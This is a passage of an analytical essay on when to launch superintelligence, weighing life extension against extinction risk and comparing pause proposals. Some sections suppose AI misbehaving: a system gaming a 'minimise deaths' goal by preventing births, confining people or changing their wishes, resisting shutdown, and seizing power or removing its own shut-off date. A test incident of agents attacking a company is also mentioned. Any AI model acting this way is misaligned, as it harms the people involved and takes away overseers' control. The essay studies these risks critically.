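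None of these polls asked whether people would accept a stated risk of human extinction in return for a much longer life, so they don't measure how much launch risk the public would tolerate. But they make it hard for a developer to claim that people would obviously agree if asked.

Bostrom doesn't say that his results entitle anyone to launch. He writes that his analysis alone implies no particular policy, because nobody fully controls the timing and any attempt to change it would have other effects. *Full speed ahead!* questions this kind of caution, and calls the paper's restriction to people now alive a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions. That is harsh, since he states the restriction openly, even in his subtitle. But his abstract also says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", which readers could easily take as permission.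 A surgeon who shows a patient that an operation would probably lengthen her life gives her a good reason to agree to it, but he still needs her consent before he operates.

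## Do much longer lives make human extinction a more central concern?

Anyone who hopes to live for a thousand years needs humanity to last that long too. People draw two conclusions from this. The first is that people who want very long lives will take risks with AI that make extinction more likely. The second is that once medicine has dealt with ageing, extinction will make up a much larger share of the dangers people still face. The second is easier to check, because it takes only some arithmetic.

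### A danger that medicine cannot remove

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a war, an engineered disease or some other disaster kills everyone. In Bostrom's model, people now have a 2.5% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes. Adding the extinction risk brings the total to 2.6%, so extinction accounts for about 4% of the risk of death and shortens the average remaining life by 18 months, from 40 years to 38.5. If people stopped ageing and their ordinary risk fell to 0.07%, the same extinction risk would account for 58% of the total and shorten life expectancy by more than 800 years, from 1,400 to about 580.

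The result depends heavily on the size of the risk:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Share of the danger today | Average years left today | Share if nobody aged | Average years left if nobody aged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | under 0.01% | 40 | 0.1% | 1,398 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 39.8 | 12% | 1,230 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 38.5 | 58% | 580 |
| 1% | 29% | 28.6 | 93% | 93 |

The top row is roughly the risk from nature. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending or ruining humanity's future in any century. Even someone who never aged could almost ignore that risk. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 10% a century, and a risk that large would have to come from people. Ord's subjective estimate of the risk from AI alone is about 10% this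 century.

A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying this year from other causes, so if the 0.1% figure for yearly extinction risk is right, extinction makes up more than half of her risk of dying this year. Over her whole life, the chance that extinction kills her is only about 6%, because ageing becomes the larger risk as she gets older. A cure for ageing would permanently keep everyone's yearly risks where hers are now.

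People can do much less on their own about extinction than about heart disease. A smoker can lower his risk of heart disease by quitting, but he can do little alone to protect himself from nuclear war. People who did not age would share most of their danger with everyone else, so they would have a stronger selfish reason to support treaties and safety research. They might still do too little, because each of them would be tempted to leave the work to others.

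The 58% figure applies best to a world in which ordinary medicine or specialised AI has ended ageing but nobody has yet built a system that could prevent human extinction. McAleese assumes that a superintelligence with the right goals could eliminate all further extinction risks. If so, people who owed their long lives to superintelligence would have little reason to fear extinction.

### Hoping for a long life and having one

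The prospect of much longer lives would make people who cared only about lifespan accept more risk in launching superintelligence, but it would also make reducing that risk more valuable. They would accept no risk if a successful launch left them with the same 40 years they have now, but up to a 97% risk if success would bring 1,400 years and the alternative was never launching. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth 0.4 years per person with 40 years at stake, and 14 years with 1,400 at stake.

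For eight billion people, that is 112 billion years of life for each percentage point of extinction risk. So anyone who cites very long lives as a reason to build superintelligence has just as strong a reason to pay for making it safe. The effect is much smaller for people who discount the future. At 3% a year, the value of one percentage point rises only from 0.18 to 0.33 years per person.

People might not respond to both reasons equally. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles than people who care about humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always make extinction less likely. Suppose a developer has a system with a 60% chance of killing everyone and will launch at any risk below 40%. If researchers publish a technique that halves the risk to 30%, he will launch a system he would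 otherwise have kept switched off.

Under rough assumptions, timing an AI launch to maximize people's lifespans more than doubles the chance of extinction compared with timing it to maximize humanity's chance of survival. Suppose launch risk falls by a tenth each year, people die at about the real rate of 0.75% a year, and a successful launch would end the 0.1% yearly risk of other disasters. By the timing formula, people who want only to live as long as possible should launch when the risk is down to about 7%. People who want only for humanity to survive should wait about 19 years longer, until it is below 1%. Another disaster has about a 2% chance of destroying humanity in those years, so their total risk is just under 3%.

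If specialised AI had already ended ageing, superintelligence could add only protection from other disasters. People who wanted only to live as long as possible should then wait until launch risk fell to about 0.9%, almost exactly the level that people who cared only about humanity would choose. So the hope of gaining a very long life makes it rational to gamble with extinction, but people who already have one should be extremely careful. Bostrom writes that individual deaths are the prominent concern if only existing people count, and that extinction becomes central only when future generations count too. This is true of people who age, but the two concerns would nearly coincide among people who didn't.

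People with much longer lives might still be impatient for superintelligence. Bostrom points out that even if nobody died, launching it eventually could make sense because it might make life much better. With a 3% discount rate and a future twice as good as the present, people who did not age should launch at a risk of about 12%.

### Everyone who might ever live

On the impersonal view, the lives of people who may come to exist also count when we judge an outcome. Extinction therefore matters enormously, no matter how long each person lives.

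In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If people instead built computers around the stars and ran minds as software, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. These figures seem to imply that almost nothing could do more good than speeding up technology, even by a moment.

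But extinction would mean losing all of those lives, while a delay would mean losing only some. Suppose the galaxies will remain usable for a billion years. Waiting ten million years wastes 1% of that time, and lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 1% of everything. Bostrom therefore concludes that one point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He tells utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, to make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. An existential risk is one that could wipe humanity out or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

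If only the deaths of people now alive count, the same one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is worth about 17 months of delay. On the impersonal view, it is worth seven million times as much delay.

A much lower estimate of the future population leads to a similar conclusion. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) mentions a calculation by the astronomer Carl Sagan. If humanity stayed on Earth for another ten million years, with a constant population and lives of 100 years, another 500 trillion people would live. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then save five trillion lives in expectation. If each counts as much as preventing one death today, that reduction would justify about 90,000 years of delay. If each counts only a thousandth as much, it would still justify about 90 years.

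Bostrom gives distant years their full weight, and his conclusion depends more on this than on the size of the universe. He says the conclusion could hold with some discounting, but it could not hold with much. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a delay of about four months loses 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify waiting only that long, rather than ten million years.

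The argument also works only if the danger eventually passes. If humanity faced a 0.1% chance of extinction every year forever, it could expect to last only another thousand years, and cutting today's risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about ten years. The philosopher David Thorstad has similarly argued that people who think extinction is likely should value preventing it less, unless they also expect the risk to fall sharply later. Many of them do expect that, often because they think superintelligence will reduce the risk.

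On the view Bostrom used in 2003, ending ageing has little value in itself, because a world like Singer's full one would lose nothing by replacing its people with equally happy new ones.

The 2026 paper points towards haste because it leaves out future generations. Bostrom had already considered leaving them out in 2003. He wrote that if no one now alive would live to see the great future, extinction would take from each of them about 40 years of life, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. He also thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them would live to see it, through life extension or what he called a technological singularity. Anyone who cared only about existing people would therefore have to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people would die of old age first. His 2026 models calculate that balance.

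So Bostrom seems to have mostly moved to a different question rather than changed his mind. He says that he originally planned to work out the best timing for humanity's long-term survival too, but put this off because the 2026 paper was already long, and that he might never do it. A reader who doesn't know the 2003 paper could easily miss that he has a well-known argument for waiting.

### Do people who might never exist count?

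The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting view by saying that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. This matches how most of us think about having children. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have enjoyed life, they haven't wronged anyone, because nobody missed out. The view also explains why a government that must choose between saving a thousand people and causing a thousand extra births should save the people.

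The best-known objection comes from Parfit. Suppose a woman has a temporary illness. If she conceives now, her child will have a painful condition but a life barely worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a different, healthy child. Almost everyone thinks she should wait. But the first child is not worse off for being born, since he would otherwise never have existed, and nobody else is harmed either. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, it is hard to say what is wrong with conceiving now. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

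Some defenders of the person-affecting view hold what are called narrow views and accept that the woman does nothing wrong. Others hold wide views, on which she should have the happier child if she is going to have one or the other. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in a 2024 working paper that neither kind of view works.

Suppose a couple can have either Amy, whose life would be barely good and scores 1, or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful and scores 100. Narrow views allow either choice. Now suppose the couple could also have both children, with a score of 10 each. Having only Amy now looks wrong, because she could have had a much better life and Bobby could have had a good one. Having both also looks wrong, because Bobby alone would have had 100. That leaves having only Bobby as the one acceptable choice. But it is hard to see why adding an option that the couple should not take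 would make it wrong to have only Amy, which was allowed before.

In Thornley's case against wide views, the couple decide whether to have Amy and, many years later, whether to have Bobby. They have Amy but not Bobby. If this is allowed, they can reach through two decisions an outcome that would have been wrong to choose in one. If it isn't allowed, they have a duty to have Bobby that a childless couple of the same age would not have. It is odd for a couple's duty to have a child at 40 to depend on whether they had a less happy child at 20.

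One reply is that it matters what the couple knew. Suppose a man believes that his clinic has only one sample of his sperm left, and that it will produce a child who is blind in one eye. He has the child. Later the clinic finds a healthy sample that it had lost. He seems free to decide that one child is enough, though it would have been callous to choose the damaged sample if both had been available at the start. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to a couple who knew from the start that they would have both chances. Thornley adds that some wide views would even forbid the couple to have Bobby if they had previously turned down the chance to have a child with a score of 101.

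The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete theory of when to create people, but less so for someone who cares most about those already alive and doesn't want to be careless with anyone she might create. Even if Thornley is right, it follows only that we have some reason to create people who would be happy. But he thinks the reason to protect humanity's future could be strong because there could be so many of these people.

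The huge numbers make it hard to find a compromise. Even if each possible person counts for a billionth as much as someone now alive, Bostrom's 10²³ biological people outweigh everyone on Earth by more than ten thousand to one. Bostrom suggests combining the views in a "moral parliament" instead. In this imaginary assembly, each moral theory, including the person-affecting view, has seats according to how plausible it is, so a larger number isn't enough for a theory to win. The parties could also bargain. Members who spoke for future generations would hardly mind waiting another 20 years for superintelligence, while members who spoke for the living might agree to wait in return for much more medical research.

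### What people now alive care about

Some of Bostrom's critics objected that his calculations misrepresent even the existing people they are meant to cover. Besides a long and pleasant life, most of us want our children to do well and the world not to end, and we may want to go on living in a world we understand. Even an analysis that leaves out people who don't exist yet can count what existing people want for them.

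Bostrom accepted that people have these wishes. He repeated that concern for parents supports the opposite conclusion from concern for children. He replied that AI might help people understand the world by explaining things better, and that most people already depend on devices and institutions they don't understand. He conceded that the wish for humanity to continue would need the separate analysis he had put off.

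If distant years of life count as much as near ones, this wish has little effect on the risk a person should accept unless it is very strong. Suppose a woman cares about humanity's survival as much as she cares about ten years of her own life, and humanity will survive if nobody launches superintelligence. The highest risk she should accept for an immediate launch falls only from 97.1% to 96.5%. To lower that limit to 50%, she would have to value humanity's survival as much as 1,320 years of her own life. But if she discounts later years at 3%, a concern worth ten present years lowers her limit from 44% to 34%.

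The two sides also disagreed about how much people care about future generations. A critic pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste to stay sealed for centuries. Bostrom replied that they spend far more on comforts for present citizens, and often leave debts for later ones. He thinks "benefit the citizens we have" is a poor description of their behaviour, but a better one than "benefit everyone who might ever live". The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. If everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, few politicians would say that nothing had gone wrong.

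Scheffler doubts that immortals could value things as we do. He also argues that people who knew humanity was about to end would lose interest in much of what gives their lives meaning. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in going to work. If Scheffler is right, extinction is bad for living people even before it happens.

Parfit claimed that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. In 2019, Stefan Schubert and colleagues tested a similar comparison, using a disaster that killed 80% of people. Only about a quarter of respondents thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no disaster and 80% dying. When the researchers told people that the survivors would go on to build an extremely good and lasting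 future, about three-quarters thought so. People apparently don't think much about distant generations unprompted, but many care about them when the subject comes up.

Another objection to the 2026 paper is that if counting only existing people justifies risking extinction now, it would also have justified every earlier generation in risking extinction for any slim chance of living for centuries.

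Suppose each generation could try a project with a 1% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life, a 20% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise no effect. People with 40 years left would gain an average of 13.6 years from the chance of success and lose eight from the chance of disaster, so by that measure they should go ahead. If ten generations in a row did so, there would be an 86% chance that humanity was extinct and only a 4% chance that anyone had a very long life, even though each generation's bet was good by its own standards.

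Bostrom's general defence is that philosophers commonly work out what follows from one moral view at a time. He notes that his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave. That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't make the advice to earlier generations look any better.

A defender of the person-affecting view could add that no earlier generation had a credible way to end ageing, and that an alchemist's elixir put only the drinker at risk. This explains why the advice did no harm in the past, but not why it would have been good advice. A bolder defender could accept that it would have been good advice. If people in 1700 had gambled and lost, we would never have existed, so we would have had nothing to complain about. The idea may horrify us partly because we benefited when they didn't gamble. Still, few people would say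 that losing the last three centuries of history would have meant losing nothing except the remaining years of those alive in 1700.

### If our successors were machines

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be terrible for AI to kill the whole human race, but Torres shows that they disagree about why. Some people, such as Narveson, object only to the suffering and early deaths involved in dying out, a view Torres mostly shares. Others think it would be a further loss, perhaps a much bigger one, if nobody were left afterwards. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person choosing celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. A smaller group thinks a world without people would be better, though almost all of them oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

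Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over about 120 years. Sidgwick would be appalled, while Narveson would see nothing bad in it if people had chosen freely. Ending ageing would make this kind of extinction far slower. If eight billion people stopped having children and each had a 0.07% chance of dying every year, the last of them would die more than 30,000 years later. They would have plenty of time to change their minds, but if the risk of some other disaster wiping them out were 0.1% a year, one would almost certainly kill them first.

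If something replaces us, it is less clear whether humanity has gone extinct. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants whose moral status is at least equal to ours, even if they are not biological. Torres observes that under these definitions, a superintelligence that qualified as humanity's successor could kill every human being without causing "human extinction". Two people can therefore agree that humanity must not go extinct even if one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other hopes to replace it.

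Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers some of this gap. If a mindless system killed everyone and filled the galaxy with machinery, intelligent life of a sort would survive, but he would presumably say that its potential had been lost. A superintelligence that kills everyone and then creates vast numbers of happy digital minds is a harder case. If only the total amount of well-being counts, those minds could easily make up for eight billion deaths. The impersonal view seemed to provide a strong reason to protect humanity from a hasty launch, but here it provides almost no reason to protect people now alive. The person-affecting view does provide a strong reason, because being killed is just as bad for them whoever comes afterwards.

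Uploading could replace *Homo sapiens* without any violence. Suppose that over a few centuries everyone chose to become software, hoping to live longer, and the last human body died. Humanity would have survived on the broad definitions, but if McMahan is right about replicas, everyone would have died through their own mistaken choice. If the software also had no experiences, nobody would be left to notice the mistake, though the copies would still say they were glad they had uploaded.

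People notice ordinary medical mistakes because patients get worse or die, but an upload that behaved exactly like the original person would show no sign of a mistake even if it weren't conscious. Some people would therefore have to keep their bodies to make sure that conscious human beings remained. They would need a cure for ageing that worked on biological bodies, and they still couldn't tell whether their uploaded friends were alive.

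## What kind of goal, if any, should ending death be for AI developers?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to end death, and he also wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence. In "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism" (2007), he reasons that if it is good to pull a child off the railway tracks and to cure a sick 45-year-old, saving a life does not become bad at some later age. In an interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow, so by induction he wants to live forever, though he can't really imagine himself a trillion years from now. Yet his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

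### The same hope at opposite speeds

People who want to hurry start from the same belief about death. In the magazine Merion West, Peter Clarke quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as saying that AI will make us immortal, so five million people die for each month of delay. The number is about right, but Domingos leaves out the lives that a delay might save. Counting lives alone, a month's delay is worthwhile if it takes more than about 0.06 percentage points off the risk that launching the AI kills everyone.

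*Immortalism*, an online essay, makes a fuller case for making the end of death an explicit aim. It adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they stand to gain so much if he exists. In the essay's version, a person who works to end death could gain an enormously long life if death is solvable, and the work still gives her life meaning if it isn't. The essay adds that effort matters more now than it did for earlier generations, because AI is making research cheaper.

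That is a good reason to fund research on ageing but a poor reason to hurry towards superintelligence, because the wager ignores the possibility that a superintelligence meant to save her kills her at 40. If that could happen, working to end death is no longer the better choice in every case, and she has to consider how likely the disaster is.

A defender of haste therefore needs some reason to think launch risk is low. In the debate *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira*, Goertzel, an AI researcher and transhumanist, argues that a superintelligence could well converge on compassionate values even if it starts out nasty. Soares expects the opposite. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he says "You don't get what you train for", and compares training an AI with natural selection, which gave people tastes that once helped them survive but led them to behave very differently when technology changed.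 The wish to live for a thousand years may be another example. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet some of those descendants would now gladly have fewer children in return for more centuries of life. Nobody can test either prediction before a superintelligence exists, but a belief that it could well become compassionate is a weak reason to risk everyone's life.

How fast someone wants to develop AI depends far more on their estimate of the risk than on their view of death. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In Bostrom's simplest test, people now alive would live an average of 1,120 more years after an immediate launch with a 20% risk, compared with 40 if nobody ever launched. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book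 implies a risk close to 100%. At 99%, the same launch would give people 14 more years, so even someone who cared only about living longer should refuse it. Hinton doesn't want to rush either. He warns that Congress has perhaps a year left to act, and his estimate supports that warning, because a 20% risk is well worth reducing before anyone takes it.

According to All Israel News, Yudkowsky wants scientists to use technology during the ban to make a group of people intelligent enough to build AGI safely, and only then resume work on it. To enforce the ban, he and Soares propose in their book that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They have a strong argument for erring on the side of delay. If we wait too long, many people die but the rest can still launch later, whereas nobody gets a second attempt after a launch that kills everyone.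 It is much less clear how governments would carry out the plan. Nobody yet knows how to make adults much more intelligent, and inspectors would have to find hidden chips in every country for decades while better algorithms made each chip more useful.

Zoltan Istvan also puts avoiding dangerous AI ahead of ending death. When he ran for US president in 2016, he toured the country in a coffin-shaped bus to persuade Americans that science could conquer death. He still expects science to reverse ageing, but when he later ran for governor of California, he said in BeInCrypto's *California Governor Candidate Warns about AI’s Critical Threat to Humanity* that humanity's greatest challenge is to avoid a superintelligence it can't control. He is less hostile to AI than Yudkowsky. He promised every Californian household a robot to do the chores, and he asks for guardrails, ideally agreed between the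 United States, China and Russia. He admits that such an agreement is unlikely and would have the United States act alone if necessary, but that wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence elsewhere.

### An extra year or two

Amodei asks for much less time than Yudkowsky. In his September 2026 essay, he argues for slowing down because AI systems have begun to help build their successors and because in July, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His central claim, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time to make AI systems act as people intend.

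He proposes three steps, with training continuing throughout. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its own employees have, so that they could check whether it follows its stated safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

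Others want a longer delay. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes putting off superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. We can compare these plans by supposing that superintelligence would end ageing on the day of its launch, so that each year's delay costs about 56 million lives:

| Who proposes the delay | Assumed length | Deaths that an earlier launch could have prevented | Fall in launch risk that would save as many people |
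|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2 years | 112 million | 1.4 points |
| AI Futures Project, if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 | 10 years | 560 million | 7 points |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, if they have to wait 30 years for cleverer people | 30 years | 1.7 billion | 21 points |

Amodei's delay is easy to justify to someone who wants to end death. It would probably cause fewer deaths than the table suggests, because researchers could keep using existing models to look for treatments. The 30-year ban is well worth it if it cuts launch risk from 95% to 5%. But if the risk starts at only 15%, the ban would cause more deaths among people now alive than it could prevent, even if it eliminated the risk.

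Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the senator wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Such a ban could not compensate people alive today with a safer launch, because there would be no launch. Someone who hopes to live for centuries could still support it, but only if they thought that a launch was very likely to fail or that people could stop ageing without superintelligence.

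Amodei treats longer life as one benefit among several. His September essay lists cures for most major diseases alongside faster economic growth, abundance and a renewal of democracy. This approach has practical advantages over making the end of death the main goal. Nearly everyone wants cures, while people disagree about living for a thousand years, and a company that promises cures hasn't committed itself to a goal that may be biologically impossible. It can also count a drug that gives people five more healthy years as a success.

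A company can't tell from a list of benefits how much risk any of them is worth, and it can always cite some benefit for building the next model. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race. Amodei would reply that staying out would leave the technology to less careful builders. Both could be right, since a careful company can improve its rivals' habits while also making them go faster.

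Even a short delay depends on people Amodei doesn't control. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, supported the proposal. President Trump rejected it, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### Specialised AI first

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent superintelligence without giving up useful AI. His *Close the gates to an inhuman future* (2023) argues for hard limits on the computing power that anyone may use to train and run AI systems. Below those limits, companies could keep making tools that people understand and control. His plan would allow systems like those used to develop rentosertib, though he doesn't single out ageing.

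Even Yudkowsky, in a 2023 article for *Time*, considered a medical exception to his proposed ban. If he could write the laws however he liked, he said, he might allow AI trained only for biology, without text from the internet, as long as it never began to talk or plan. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

The idea fits the broader policy of differential technological development, which Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) defines as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that make people safer. With a drug for ageing, people would lose less by waiting for a safer AI, especially if they are already old, though the drug wouldn't protect anyone from a hostile AI.

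The limits would still affect biology. Eight of the best chips of 2024 roughly match the peak speed of the hardware DeepMind used to train AlphaFold 2, so even Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would have allowed that system without monitoring. But those eight chips would take about ten years to train ESM3, a protein model released in 2024. A serious AI programme against ageing would therefore need official permission for its larger models, and officials would have to decide which were safe. That would be difficult, because a model that helps design proteins to repair tissue might also help design a toxin.

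Competition creates another problem. David Wood, a futurist who campaigns for the abolition of ageing, discusses on dw2blog several ways to avoid catastrophe, including narrow AI. He points out that a similar plan, under which AI systems would only give answers for people to check, has a weakness because other developers might let their systems act directly in the world if they thought it would be faster. A drug company would likewise want to use a general AI agent if the agent could run its laboratory twice as fast as its scientists could with specialised tools.

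A developer who chooses this route also has to accept that it may extend life by 20 years rather than 1,000. But it would not require risking human extinction, so it is the easiest of the plans to defend to people who never asked for a longer life.

### What goes wrong with "minimise deaths"

Suppose developers built a superintelligence and gave it the simplest version of the goal, which is to minimise the number of human deaths. Everyone who is born eventually dies, with or without ageing. The eight billion people now alive will therefore account for eight billion deaths, and each year's 130 million births will add another 130 million. The system could keep the total to eight billion, the lowest possible, by preventing all future births. Killing everyone immediately would give the same total and prevent births more reliably. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* has a similar example,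 in which a machine told to cure cancer can do it by killing everyone who might get the disease.

If the system counted only deaths in the coming year, it would no longer score well by killing people. But it would score well by keeping dying patients on ventilators after they had asked to be taken off, and by keeping healthy people away from cars, mountains and one another. The system would gain more from confining people as medicine improved. After a cure for ageing, most of the remaining deaths would be accidents, suicides and killings. Confining an 80-year-old today adds very little to her life, but if confining everyone prevented 70% of deaths in a population with a yearly death rate of 0.07%, average remaining life would rise from 1,430 years to about 4,800.

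Doctors have shown how a target like this can distort decisions. New York State publishes the death rates of cardiologists' patients who have a procedure to widen blocked heart arteries. In a 2005 survey by Craig Narins and colleagues, 79% of these cardiologists agreed that publication had sometimes influenced whether they performed the procedure. A doctor can lower his patients' death rate by turning away those most likely to die, who may also need treatment most.

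Developers could try to improve the wording, but each version leaves a gap:

| What the system aims for | A bad way to achieve it |
|---|---|
| Fewest deaths ever | Prevent all births, or kill everyone now |
| Fewest deaths this year | Confine the healthy and keep the dying alive against their will |
| Most years of life | Keep as many people as possible alive in a coma |
| Most years of healthy life | Force treatment on people who refuse it |
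| Most years of healthy life that people want | Change what people want |

The last version is by far the best. It makes health part of the aim, requires consent to treatment and lets people stop when they have had enough. *Immortalism* includes the same limit when it says that your death is bad for you "for as long as you would like to live". But a very persuasive system could convince a contented woman that she wants another 500 years, or convince a patient who is expensive to treat that he doesn't want to live any longer. So the objective would also have to rule out influencing people's wishes to improve the score, and it is hard to distinguish that influence from honest advice. Children can't consent for themselves, and a man with severe depression may ask to die and later be glad that nobody helped him. Families, doctors and courts already struggle with these cases, and it would be reckless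 to settle them in advance with one formula.

Any system with such an objective would have a reason to resist being switched off, because more people might die once it stopped working. The freedom to stop therefore has to include people's freedom to stop the AI. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a superintelligence might create a future that people now think they want, but in which they have permanently lost something essential to a good life. An example would be a world where people stayed healthy and never died but were held prisoner.

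Soares doubts that training would give a system the intended goal, however well developers expressed it. This is a strong reason for developers to keep ending ageing as their own aim and to give AI systems smaller tasks whose results people can check, such as designing a single drug.

### Whose view of death?

Some people think developers shouldn't aim to end death at all. In "L'Chaim and Its Limits" (2001), Leon Kass argues that people who long for immortality really want something that extra years can't give them, such as wisdom, goodness or closeness to God. In his encyclical *Spe Salvi* (2007), Pope Benedict XVI similarly wrote that people want to put death off for as long as they can, but that living without end would be monotonous and finally unbearable. He thought Christians should hope for a different kind of life instead of more of this one.

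Kass may be right about the deepest human longings, but a longer life could satisfy other wishes. A man who wants to learn the cello well could do it with another 20 years. Kass's argument also gives no one a reason to stop a neighbour from taking a life-extending treatment, and developers who accepted it would have trouble deciding which research to give up. If they may use AI to prevent dementia, heart disease and cancer, it is hard to see why they must stop when one drug turns out to delay all three.

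Accepting mortality doesn't usually mean refusing medicine. In a saying attributed to Muhammad, he tells people to seek treatment because God has made a remedy for every disease except old age. Jewish law allows people to break almost any commandment to save a life. Buddhists traditionally count the craving for continued existence among the causes of suffering, yet the Buddha allowed his monks to take medicine. Fedorov, a devout Christian, wanted to raise the dead. Secular people disagree just as much about extending life. Musk thinks extending life is a solvable problem, but Clarke reports that Musk has also argued against it, saying that society would stagnate.

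Governments that spend public money on ageing therefore have to justify it to people with very different views of death. Clarke thinks the public has already agreed. He cites a survey in which 81% of American voters wanted their taxes to pay for medical research, and says that anyone willing to pay for ending cancer has implicitly agreed to defer death. But ending cancer would add about three years to a typical 60-year-old's life, and a voter can want those three years for everyone without wanting a society in which people live to 1,000.

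John Rawls argued that when a state decides basic political questions, it should rely on reasons that citizens of different faiths and philosophies could all accept. The possibility that research may prevent dementia is such a reason, but the claim that death is an evil humanity must defeat is not. A government can fund work on ageing to improve health and leave each patient to decide how long to continue treatment. It can't be perfectly neutral, since the research may make very long lives possible and change society for people who didn't want them. But refusing all such research would favour people who accept death over people who don't, and people who wanted to live longer would die as a result.

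A private company has more freedom. Retro Biosciences may devote itself to longer life, just as a religious order may devote itself to prayer, because people who disagree can decline to invest, work there or take its drugs. But nobody can opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. Even a good mission doesn't entitle a company to impose the risk of that launch on people who reject the mission, or who share it but would rather wait.

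A Catholic who looks forward to heaven and a transhumanist who has paid to have his brain frozen can both support a pause on developing superintelligence, and can keep debating immortality during it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* describes a statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Paolo Benanti, the priest who advises the Pope on AI, signed the statement. Pope Leo XIV has since written that AI "needs to be disarmed", in an encyclical quoted in The Nation's *Tom Steyer Is Prepared to Take On the AI Billionaires*.

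### Should artificial minds be ageless?

Software doesn't have to wear out, so developers might one day have to decide whether an artificial mind should age. In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, Gibson (2024) asks whether the designers of an AGI that matters morally as much as a person should build in a date on which it shuts down for good. Without one, people could owe it electricity and repairs forever, and if it seized power it might never lose it. Gibson thinks prudence favours a shut-off date but doesn't justify the harm, which he compares to altering an embryo so that it will live for 40 years instead of 80. If the system has no experiences or interests, the comparison fails and designers may do as they like. If it does have them, Gibson seems right, partly because a shut-off date would be poor protection. A system powerful enough to rule over people could probably remove the date or copy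 itself without it. Limiting what an AI may control would address the danger more directly, without killing the AI.
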